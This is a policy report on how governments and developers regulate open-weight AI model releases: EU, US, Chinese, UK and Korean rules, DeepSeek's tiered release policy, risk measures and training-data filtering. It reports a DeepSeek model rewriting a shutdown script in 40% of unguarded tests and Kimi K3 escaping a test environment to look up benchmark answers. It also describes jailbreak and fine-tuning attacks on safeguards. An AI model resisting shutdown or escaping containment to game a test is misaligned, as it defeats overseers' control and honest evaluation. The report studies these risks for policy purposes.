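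They published their findings on 23 July, and Moonshot released the weights four days later. Neither government had the power to stop the release. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) says that China did, and concludes that Chinese officials did not regard the release as an unacceptable risk. That seems to describe the outcome correctly, but it does not show whether the officials had measured the risk or how much risk they would have accepted.

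### How much the hosted filters change the result

Concordia AI measured the filters' effect by testing a DeepSeek model with and without them, as described in its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). DeepSeek commissioned the work for a fee agreed in advance but had no say in the design or the findings.

In the best-known result, Concordia AI measured how often the model rewrote a script that would have shut it down. The model did so in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. The 40% rate applies to anyone who runs the downloaded weights without adding guardrails.

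The 40% figure describes the model's behaviour in an artificial setting, not the chance of losing control of it. Concordia AI found that the model had only limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long. It also found frequent signs that the model had recognised the shutdown exercise as a test, and it advises caution in reading the result. A model might behave better when it detects a test, or it might treat the script as an obstacle in a puzzle, so the figure could be too low or too high.

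The results for deliberate misuse are easier to interpret. When Concordia AI's testers kept adapting their attempts to get around the model's safeguards, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of harm. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. Concordia AI ran these tests through DeepSeek's online interface and did not retrain the model, so hostile fine-tuning might lower the scores further.

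Few developers have done even this much. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, reviewed how developers evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. It used four criteria for an evaluation suited to the particular risks of open weights. One family met all four, and most met none. The review came out before the release of K3. Some developers may also have run tests that they never published, but a foreign government cannot rely on results it has not seen.

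One reason for the poor record is the computing required. Casper and colleagues note that fine-tuning takes a lot of it, which makes hostile testing particularly hard to carry out across thousands of models. It would help if countries accepted each other's results, so that a well-designed hostile test of a given file would not need repeating in each country. They could do this without agreeing on what result is good enough.

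### Absolute and marginal risk

A test can measure a model's danger, but someone still has to decide how much is too much. Absolute risk is the total harm expected from people using the model, including harm they could have done with other tools, while marginal risk is only the harm that the release adds. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that governments should judge openness by marginal risk.

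An invented example shows how the two differ. Suppose criminals in each of two countries attempt a certain kind of attack 1,000 times a year. Unaided, they produce a working attack 2% of the time. With the best existing open-weight model they succeed 4% of the time, and with a new model 5%. Country A's defences stop 90% of working attacks before they do harm, and country B's stop 50%.

| What the criminals use | Working attacks in each country | Harmful attacks in A | Harmful attacks in B |
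|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| Best existing open-weight model | 40 | 4 | 20 |
| New model | 50 | 5 | 25 |

The absolute risk of the new model is five harmful attacks a year in A and 25 in B. To find the marginal risk, multiply the number of attempts by the rise in the success rate, and then by the share of attacks that the defences miss:

- Country A: 1,000 × (0.05 − 0.04) × 0.1 = 1 extra harmful attack
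- Country B: 1,000 × (0.05 − 0.04) × 0.5 = 5 extra harmful attacks

Both governments can accept the same measurement, a rise from 4% to 5%, and reach opposite decisions. If each will tolerate three extra harmful attacks a year, Country A could allow any model with a success rate of up to 7%, while Country B would have to stop at 4.6%. They need different pass marks because their defences differ, even though they value safety equally and agree about the science. Tse and colleagues argue more generally that one model can be above the acceptable limit in one society and below it in another, depending on how well each can withstand and recover from the harm.

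This would be a strong argument for country-specific standards if the product stayed in the country that approved it. With open weights, A's approval also causes the five extra attacks in B. A regulator in A that counted only domestic harm would leave those five out and count one attack. B therefore has a good reason to want its own pass mark, but it has no way to apply it to A's developers.

The example also holds the number of attempts fixed, which makes the new model look safer than it may be. If the model were so cheap or easy to use that attempts doubled, it would produce 100 working attacks in each country. Harmful attacks would rise from 4 to 10 in A and from 20 to 50 in B, a much larger increase than the gain in skill alone would cause. Laboratory tests don't measure how many people will try, so regulators have to estimate it, and they may well disagree.

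### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its rules for deciding which weights to release. In it, the company says it will keep publishing open weights but no longer considers every model suitable for publication. The fullest account is Cheng's (2026) article in the Chinese technology press, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that the policy requires separate approvals for offering a model as a hosted service and for publishing its weights. A model that is safe enough to host may therefore still fail the test for publication. DeepSeek assesses both release routes for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For each risk, it examines what the model can do, whether the model tends to do it, and whether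 the safeguards available on that route reduce the risk enough.

DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight models and with the leading frontier models, which developers offer only through services they control. It assigns the model a tier for each kind of risk, because a model that is mediocre overall could still be the best available at one dangerous task.

- **L1:** The model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may host it and publish the weights once it passes the usual safety evaluation.
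- **L2:** The model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but is below the frontier. DeepSeek must analyse how close the model comes to certain "red lines", meaning outcomes it regards as unacceptable. Before publishing the weights it must also apply its safeguards strictly, giving preference to those that still work after release, complete guardrail-free testing, consider a staged release and get explicit approval from its ethics committee.
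- **L3:** The model matches or beats the frontier. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless the red-line analysis shows a margin of safety, which it must record internally.

Cheng lists guardrail-free testing as a condition for L2, but Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that every model intended for open release must go through it for all four kinds of risk. Both describe the procedure as removing the service's filters. This is less demanding than OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss, which included training the model to be harmful.

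For each danger, DeepSeek's staff must record its severity, its likelihood, the uncertainty and its source, and the release's marginal and cumulative contribution. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to Ifeng Tech's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two deputies. They come from DeepSeek's management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and they can invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews reports that the people who evaluate a model must be independent of those who manage its release. It also reports that the policy relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers, and that DeepSeek does not promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for the strongest models. Each release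 will come with a summary of the test results and the reasons for publishing, but the summary may not include the size of that margin.

This is a considerable improvement on a release with no stated rule, and it brings a leading Chinese developer's list of harms close to the American and European ones. The Chinese documents still disagree about loss of control. DeepSeek tests for it, but Tse and colleagues leave it out of the risks they identify for open-weight release because they see no substantial evidence that publishing the weights makes it worse. Concordia AI's assessment put V4 Pro 0813's dangerous abilities below those of the best open-weight models in every area, which would apparently make it an L1 model. The shutdown result would not raise its tier, because the tiers depend on ability, but DeepSeek could still consider the result in its safety evaluation.

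### The baseline problem

The boundaries between DeepSeek's tiers move whenever another company releases a better model. Suppose DeepSeek has an unpublished model that is slightly better at cyberattacks than any open-weight rival, which puts it in L2. If a company in another country publishes something stronger, DeepSeek's unchanged model drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval. Progress in closed models can move a model from L3 to L2 in the same way.

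Özcan and colleagues made a similar complaint about OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss. It applies to any rule that relies on marginal risk alone, because small increases add up. In the invented example, suppose country B allows each new model to add up to five harmful attacks a year, and developers publish five models in succession, each raising the success rate by one percentage point. Every model passes, but together they raise the success rate from 4% to 9% and the number of harmful attacks in B from 20 to 45 a year.

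A single careless release can do the same damage immediately. If a company in a country with no rule publishes a model with a 9% success rate, a developer elsewhere with an 8% model can truthfully say that its release adds nothing. A strict regulator would have to approve a model it would have rejected the week before, even though its law and defences had not changed.

Marginal risk is still often the right measure for a single decision. Once the 9% model is available, blocking the 8% one protects almost nobody and deprives researchers and businesses of a useful tool. But using marginal risk as the only rule for a long series of decisions is a problem, because it never gives a reason to stop.

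Wallace and colleagues recognised this in their study and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically check whether the cumulative trend has changed what is safe to release. DeepSeek's red lines are a partial remedy because they stay fixed whatever competitors publish, but the red-line analysis is required only at L2 and above. A model could therefore be exempt from the analysis because someone else had already released a more dangerous one.

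A firmer remedy is for governments to set a ceiling on absolute risk, or to fix the baseline at a certain date and not update it automatically. In the example, B could accept no more than 30 harmful attacks a year in total and so refuse any model with a success rate above 6%. That rule would stop the gradual rise in risk from B's own developers. But a developer abroad could still release a model with a 9% success rate, and the ceiling would then restrict B's developers with little gain in safety. A ceiling works only if it also binds the developers likely to reach it first, most of whom are currently Chinese.

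## What the EU, the United States, China and the United Kingdom require

As of December 2026, none of these four governments limits how dangerous an open-weight model may be. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce their risks, and it can order a model off the market. China makes developers register exports of certain AI technology, but it has proposed to approve open releases almost automatically. The United States has state laws about disclosure but no federal rule on releasing models, and the United Kingdom tests models when their developers agree. Moonshot did not need permission from any of the four to publish Kimi K3.

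### Compute thresholds

Most of these laws use training compute to identify the models that need attention. Regulators measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP. California, New York and China's draft export rules use 10^26, ten times as much. The higher threshold comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, which required developers to report on models above it.

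A common estimate of a language model's training compute is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The factor is 6 because, for each token, training takes about two operations per weight to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the weight. N can be much smaller than the total number of weights because many large models send each token through only a few parts of the network.

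Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K2, had about 1 trillion weights, used about 32 billion of them for each token and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

K2 was therefore well below the EU's threshold despite its size. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. If it uses the same share of them per token as K2 did, about 90 billion, it would have crossed 10^25 after 18.6 trillion tokens, a fifth more than K2's training data. It would have needed about 186 trillion tokens to reach 10^26, several times what developers have usually reported. K3 is therefore probably above the European threshold and below the Californian one. This estimate is rough because Moonshot may have changed the share of weights used per token, and the formula leaves out later training by trial and error, which can take a lot of computing.

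Governments like compute thresholds because developers can work out how much compute a model will use before training starts. But compute is becoming a worse sign of danger, because better methods produce the same ability with less of it. Developers can also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in a July 2026 statement on Anthropic's website that distillation takes much less compute than training from scratch and can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. If he is right, a rule based only on compute will miss some of the models it was meant to cover.

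The rules also count training computation differently. The European Commission's guidelines include computing used to generate artificial training data, while California's law counts the original training plus any later fine-tuning. Two regulators with the same threshold could therefore disagree about whether a model had crossed it.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including by offering its weights for download, wherever the developer is based. Developers must write technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements and do not need to appoint a representative in the EU. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview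 of the Code of Practice*, the voluntary code also exempts open-source developers from model documentation unless their model poses systemic risk.

To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information about how to use the model, under a licence that lets people use, change and share it freely. The Commission explained these conditions in guidelines of July 2025, which the law firm Skadden describes in *EU's General-Purpose AI Obligations Are Now in Force, With New Guidance* (2025). A licence fails if it forbids commercial use or requires some users to obtain a separate commercial licence. K3's licence appears to fail because it requires some large businesses to sign a separate agreement.

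K3 would probably lose the relief anyway, because no model with "systemic risk" qualifies for it. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, though the developer can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the Commission's AI Office can do this based on a model's capabilities, and the Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

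Designating K3 would be easy to defend on those grounds. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August K3 escaped from a closed test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

A developer whose model reaches the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It then has to test the model (including with hostile prompts), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply to both open and closed models, but the Act does not make the developer wait for the Commission's approval before publishing.

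The Code of Practice comes closer to one. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and to send the AI Office a report on the model. Each company sets its own criteria for "acceptable". No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories in August 2025. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

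#### People who modify a model

Under the guidelines, someone who fine-tunes another developer's model becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original model's training compute is unknown and the model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

That limit is far too high to catch people who remove safeguards. Training K3 on 100 million tokens of harmful requests with helpful answers would take about 5 × 10^19 FLOP on the estimate above, around a sixty-thousandth of the limit. Someone who does this may break other laws, but does not take on a model provider's duties under the Act. A lower limit would also bring in thousands of hobbyists and small companies that adapt models to a language or a trade. Harmful and useful changes can take the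 same amount of computing, so a rule about modifiers would have to look at what the change does.

#### A security duty that depends on other people's releases

The Code contains a version of the baseline problem. Signatories must protect their models' weights from theft, but a model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This is reasonable in that a thief has little reason to steal a model that is worse than a free one. But a release in Beijing can then reduce the security a company in Paris has to maintain. Because the exemption depends on relative capability and not on the harm a model could do, the security requirement weakens whenever open-weight models improve.

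#### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, examine a model itself, require a developer to reduce risks, and restrict a model's availability or order its withdrawal. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Moonshot published K3's weights six days before those powers began. K3 is still not exempt, because only models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. If K3 has systemic risk, Moonshot must notify the Commission, provide a risk assessment and appoint a representative in the EU. It is a separate question whether the Commission could make a company in Beijing comply, and what a withdrawal order could do about copies people have already downloaded.

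### The United States: federal policy

The American government has examined open weights for years without regulating them. Biden's executive order asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to study their risks and benefits. The NTIA reported in July 2024 that there was too little evidence to justify restrictions. It advised the government to collect evidence, watch for signs that the marginal risk was rising and prepare to act if it did. The best open-weight models were much weaker then, so the report's method is more useful today than its conclusion.

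The US government came closest to controlling weights in January 2025, when the Commerce Department announced that companies would need a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, point out that the rule did not apply to published weights and that the government rescinded it two days before companies had to comply. The rule also had a moving threshold, like the one in the EU Code, because it did not cover closed models weaker than the best open-weight model.

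Cheung and Wang conclude that the US government has no legal tool for controlling published weights. They cite Chinese legal scholars who reached the same view and expected Chinese models to spread worldwide in a way American regulators would find hard to block.

In practice the US government relies on voluntary testing, such as CAISI's July test of K3. In August 2026 the administration's voluntary review of advanced models reportedly left out open-weight models. On safety grounds these models need review most, because they are the only ones developers cannot correct after release, though excluding them makes some sense if the aim is to avoid burdening companies that give models away.

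The US government has some influence over how K3 was made. Constantin reports that in July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. Export controls on chips can slow a foreign developer, but they are a poor substitute for a release rule because they treat harmless and dangerous models the same way.

### The July 2026 dispute over open weights

Kimi K3 started a debate in the United States about whether to ban Chinese open-weight models. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, connects the debate to worries in Washington about the models' spread abroad and the speed of Chinese progress. Some officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using the models. Cheung and Wang note that people in Washington were also discussing country-of-origin labels for models.

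Many technology companies responded with an open letter defending open weights. They argued that open weights widen access to the AI economy, strengthen competition and give customers more control. They also claimed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. They wanted targeted legal and commercial rules for distillation.

Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei replied that the company had never advocated one, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that a ban would not reduce misuse, because the legitimate American businesses that obeyed it are unlikely to include criminals and terrorists. Those businesses would lose a cheap tool, while the people the government was worried about would keep downloading the models.

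Amodei proposed mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, whether open or closed and from any country. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He wanted to use the tests to determine whether open weights add to the risk. He also wrote that testing would have to be global to work, which means China would have to take part. He thought this might be possible for biological weapons, since China has its own reasons to prevent them.

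He disagreed most with the letter's claim that openness favours defenders over attackers. In biology, he argued, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when it goes well. The claim is more convincing for software, where a defender who finds a flaw first can repair it, though the benefit depends on how quickly people install the repair. Neither side produced measurements, and the answer may well differ between biology and software, so the claim is weak support for a general rule.

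All the participants had money at stake. Anthropic sells closed models and competes with free ones, while many companies benefit from models they can run without paying Anthropic. These financial interests are a reason to examine the arguments carefully, but they do not show which side is right. A test that applied the same pass mark to open and closed models would also be a risk for Anthropic, whose models are among the most capable.

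Amodei went further in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he called for a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape regulation to suit themselves and keep out rivals, according to the Axios article *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The worry is reasonable for open weights in particular, because a company that gives its model away has less revenue to pay for testing. Exempting weaker models would protect most small developers, but not a small company that built a very capable model.

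Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), an analysis in Transformer, judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. Even if Congress agreed on testing in general, it would still have to decide whether to leave out open-weight models, as the voluntary review does, or include them, as Amodei would.

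### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Every developer of such a model must publish basic information about it when deploying it, and must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must publish summaries of their assessments for each new model.

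The law has no exemption for open weights. It defines "deploy" to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, which fits an open-weight release. Like the EU's Act, it does not let the state refuse a release. A large developer can lawfully publish dangerous weights if it has described its procedures honestly and followed them. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers.

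SB 53 handles the baseline problem better than most rules. A model's output does not count towards catastrophic risk if substantially the same information is already publicly available from a source other than a foundation model. A textbook can therefore be part of the baseline, but a developer in California could not defend a dangerous model by pointing to a similar open-weight model from a Chinese company. The clause covers only information, so it does not extend to a model carrying out a cyberattack.

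If the compute estimate above is right, the law probably does not cover K3. Even if it does, Moonshot faces the heavier duties and the fines only if it and its affiliates earned more than $500 million in the previous year. The strongest open-weight model of July 2026 may therefore have created no legal duties in California, where much of the American AI industry is based.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. It now mainly requires developers to publish frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both state laws face some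 legal uncertainty because Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

### China: proposals for tiers

Chinese lawyers have discussed stricter rules for open weights than the government has adopted so far. Cheung and Wang describe a Supreme People's Court meeting in May 2026 at which Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of regulation. Developers of ordinary open-source technology would only file information with a regulator. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and be subject to export controls. Core technology that affects national security would normally stay closed, or be opened only within a strictly controlled group.

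Another scholar, Huang Li, proposed a list of models that nobody may publish. A developer would have to keep a model's weights private if people could use them to work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or to find weaknesses in computer systems. This is the closest of the Chinese proposals to a safety standard in the sense used here, because it depends on what the model could help someone do. A strict reading of the second condition would bar the release of almost every good coding model, since programmers also need to find weaknesses to fix them.

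China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) to discuss restrictions on the most advanced models, according to a July Reuters report that Cheung and Wang cite. At those meetings, officials raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence. They seem to have been at least as worried about losing technology to foreigners as about misuse.

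China has strong reasons to keep publishing weights. Cheung and Wang explain that outside developers improve the models, which partly makes up for China's shortage of computing power, and that Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to the models. Government departments, banks and the armed forces can also run an open-weight model offline, on secret data, without depending on a supplier. An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little, because few people have the computing power to run them at a scale that would threaten China. That is less reassuring for other countries, because several hosting companies offered K3 almost immediately.

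### China: the export rules of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's Commerce Ministry and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. The proposal, Announcement No. 48 (2026), excludes technology that has already become public through open-source release or academic papers. It is much narrower than the "AI ban" described in social media posts and some headlines. The ministries invited comments until 15 November.

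The announcement also contains a temporary rule that took effect the same day. Until the final list comes into force, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register with the Commerce Ministry. Registration applies when a developer sells a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign ownership or control. An open-weight release can count as licensing for use abroad, since its licence lets people there use the model. The exporter must state the recipient, destination country, purpose and expected price, which suits a sale to one company better than a free download open to anyone.

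Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国"AI禁令"震动全球*, sets out the proposed thresholds for large models. The export of a model's core technology would be restricted if any one of these were true:

- training took at least 10^26 operations
- the model has at least 2 trillion weights
- its ability ranks in the world's top ten

K3 meets the second condition whatever its training compute. DeepSeek V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, doesn't meet it, but Rong ranks the model in the top ten. The ranking has a defect similar to that of a marginal-risk rule, because a model could leave the restricted group when foreign companies release better ones. The number of weights is also an odd measure of danger, since a smaller, newer model can easily be more capable than a larger, older one.

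Other parts of the draft set limits based on a model's training data and intended use. Yuyuan Tantian (2026), in *"中国AI禁令"是怎么回事*, explains that a model trained on China's "core data", a legal category for the most sensitive information, could not be exported, however small it was. A model trained on "important data", the next category down, would be restricted. The draft would also prohibit the export of high-performance agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, if they were built mainly for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. Yuyuan Tantian is a commentary account affiliated with the state broadcaster, so its account is good evidence of how officials want people to understand the rules, but weak evidence of how they will apply them.

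#### How the rules treat open-source release

China's Commerce Ministry, as reported by the state news agency Xinhua, includes open-source release among the exports that would get an automatic licence. The ministry's phrase for this roughly means that an export can leave as soon as the exporter declares it. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) gives the same account, in which the draft restricts models above 2 trillion weights, leaves out those already released openly and offers automatic licences for future open releases.

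Customers abroad could keep using Chinese models through an app, a website or a programming interface, because the ministry does not count these as exports of technology. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad would require a licence, although an automatic one would be available if the Chinese company used its own overseas cloud. A Chinese company might therefore face more scrutiny for installing a private model for one foreign bank than for publishing its weights to the whole world. This makes sense as a way to keep valuable technology under Chinese control while supporting open source, but it would be a very strange way to prevent misuse.

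Some entries do concern misuse, and the ministry's spokesperson cited the danger from terrorists and other non-state groups as a reason for control. Xinhua's report lists technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI among the prohibited exports, and AI-assisted discovery of software flaws among the restricted ones. General models are now good at both tasks, so a broad reading of the malicious-code entry would forbid the export of models that the open-source provision is supposed to allow. In published answers to reporters, the ministry stressed that most of the proposed entries have specific technical limits, which makes a broad reading less likely.

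The draft is also partly country-specific, because it promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July 2026. This preference is a milder version of American plans to sort countries by how far Washington trusts them, although Yuyuan Tantian contrasts China's approach with those plans. The preference makes little difference to open-weight models, which are equally available to members and non-members.

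The draft's top tier is similar to the one Chen proposed, but its middle tier is much weaker. Chen wanted a security assessment before developers could release frontier models openly. The draft would grant an automatic licence instead, and the ministry's explanation does not make that licence depend on a test of what the model can do. DeepSeek's December policy is therefore stricter about dangerous capabilities than the government's proposed rule.

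#### The first registrations

Yuyuan Tantian reported in October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered without difficulty and completed their open releases and overseas licensing. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models, so the registrations did not open a new market. They show that the ministry expects developers to register open releases and that registration was quick, at least in these cases. Two successful registrations, reported by a source close to the government, cannot show whether the ministry would ever refuse one.

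K3 is outside the new rules because Moonshot published it in July. Rong treats it as public technology even though its licence restricts some commercial users. The licence therefore seems to make no difference in China, although it probably disqualifies K3 from open-source relief in the EU. Before October, the main Chinese law applying to K3 was the 2023 Interim Measures, which require a security assessment and a filing for services offered to the public in China that could influence opinion. They cover Moonshot's chatbot but do not require approval for publishing model weights.

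K3.1 Pro is a better test. Moonshot announced it on 23 October, a week after registration became compulsory, and published its weights in November. It is an upgrade of a model with nearly 3 trillion weights, so it should exceed the size threshold, and its weights were not yet public when the rules began. Moonshot would therefore have had to register it.

Constantin reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data before the release. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, K3.1 Pro solved 81% of tasks, against 90.5% for a version trained on the uncut data and 33.3% for K3. Moonshot voluntarily reduced the risk somewhat, but still published a model far better at hacking than the one British and American testers examined in July. A registration that records price and destination would not reveal that increase in hacking ability.

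### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no AI-specific statute and no rule on releasing models. Its AI Security Institute is part of a government department and has no regulatory powers, so it cannot fine a company or delay a release. It tests models when developers agree or when the weights are already public. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, but the government has not introduced a bill. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles, in a proposed "Manchester Compact", should come first.

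The British process for K3 therefore ended with the institute's July test. But the voluntary approach produced a public measurement before the weights came out, which the EU's binding law did not. The institute's weakness is that it depends on cooperation, which a developer expecting bad results could refuse.

Ordinary criminal law still applies to people who misuse a model, and it can also apply to the model file itself. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, would make it an offence to possess or supply anything made or adapted for producing images of child sexual abuse, including computer files. It could cover an image model fine-tuned for this purpose, but probably not the general model it came from. The bill would therefore restrict the release of a modified model based on the purpose of the modification, without needing a compute threshold. This works because no one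 has a legitimate use for such a tool, whereas a model that can find flaws in software has legitimate uses.

### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to manage the risks of very large models, and its decree uses 10^26 operations as one of the conditions. Neither that law nor Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025, which contains no penalties, has a separate release rule for open weights. California and China also use the 10^26 figure, which makes it the most widely shared part of any standard so far, but the duties attached to it are quite different. In California, any developer of a model above the threshold must publish basic information about the model, and one with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. In China, the figure is still only a proposed threshold for export licences.

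### The rules side by side

| System | Trigger | Main duty | Treatment of open weights | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act | General-purpose model on the EU market; stricter duties above 10^25 FLOP or by designation | Documentation and copyright policy; for systemic risk, testing, risk reduction and incident reports | Relief from some paperwork, lost at systemic risk | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million; restriction or withdrawal |
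| US: federal | None in law | Voluntary testing | Reportedly outside the voluntary review | None |
| California: SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Published information, incident reports and, for large developers, a risk framework | Same as closed models | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| New York: RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers of models above 10^26 operations | Published risk framework; incident reports within 72 hours | No exemption | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
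| China: 2023 Interim Measures | Public AI service in China that could influence opinion | Security assessment and filing | Cover the service, not publication of the weights | Warning, correction order or suspension of the service |
| China: Announcement No. 48 | Export of a listed technology; for large models, 10^26 operations, 2 trillion weights or a top-ten rank | Registration now; a licence once the list is final | Already public models excluded; automatic licence proposed for new releases | None stated for failing to register; fines or prosecution for unlicensed export once listed |
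| UK | None in law | Voluntary testing by the AI Security Institute | Tested like closed models | None specific to releases |

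## Whether safety rules can be built into the weights

A safety rule built into the weights would be universal, because every copy of the model, in any country, would contain it. Refusal training does not achieve this, because people who have the weights can easily remove it. Researchers have tried three methods intended to be more durable: leaving dangerous material out of the training data, training models to resist later changes, and confining dangerous knowledge to a part of the network that the developer can delete. So far they have had some success at keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model, but very little at preventing a model from revealing dangerous knowledge it already has.

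### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A language model learns most of its facts during pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses a huge collection of text. If that collection contains very little about weaponising viruses, someone who removes the model's refusals will still get little information on the subject from it.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with a two-stage filter. Software first searched every document for terms that a language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on risky biology. More than 90% of the documents searched contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the training data. A small classifier then assessed the rest, and the whole process used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. For the main stage of pretraining, the researchers used a stricter version that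 skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more of the terms, about 8% of the collection.

Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered. They tested the models with questions on biology that is relevant to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The filtered models did much worse on these questions but about as well as the others on unrelated subjects. They also resisted hostile fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights). Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, had failed within several hundred steps. Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid the other safeguards in the comparison.

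Ten thousand steps is still not many. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run a hundred steps can run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They expect good training text to be the real obstacle, which is plausible, though they did not test it. They reason that the harmless dataset and test they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and that dangerous material would be harder to assemble.

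Later results are less encouraging. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the same models and disputes that the missing data explains their resistance. *DETER* (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, in models of up to about a billion weights. The largest filtered model caught up with an unfiltered one after training on only 100,000 tokens of medical text. Filtering the data and also training the model against the subject raised this to 2.1 million tokens, about 20 times as many but only 0.01% of the model's original training. These experiments used different subjects, model sizes and measures, so their numbers are not directly comparable. But a regulator who had read only *Deep Ignorance* would probably expect too much of filtering.

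*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments with models of up to 1.8 billion weights in which filtering removed more of the targeted subject from larger models. Filtering is already the usual safeguard for AI models of biology. The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open left large sets of viral data out of training. Other researchers later improved some of Evo 2's risky abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing data.

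### Where filtering fails

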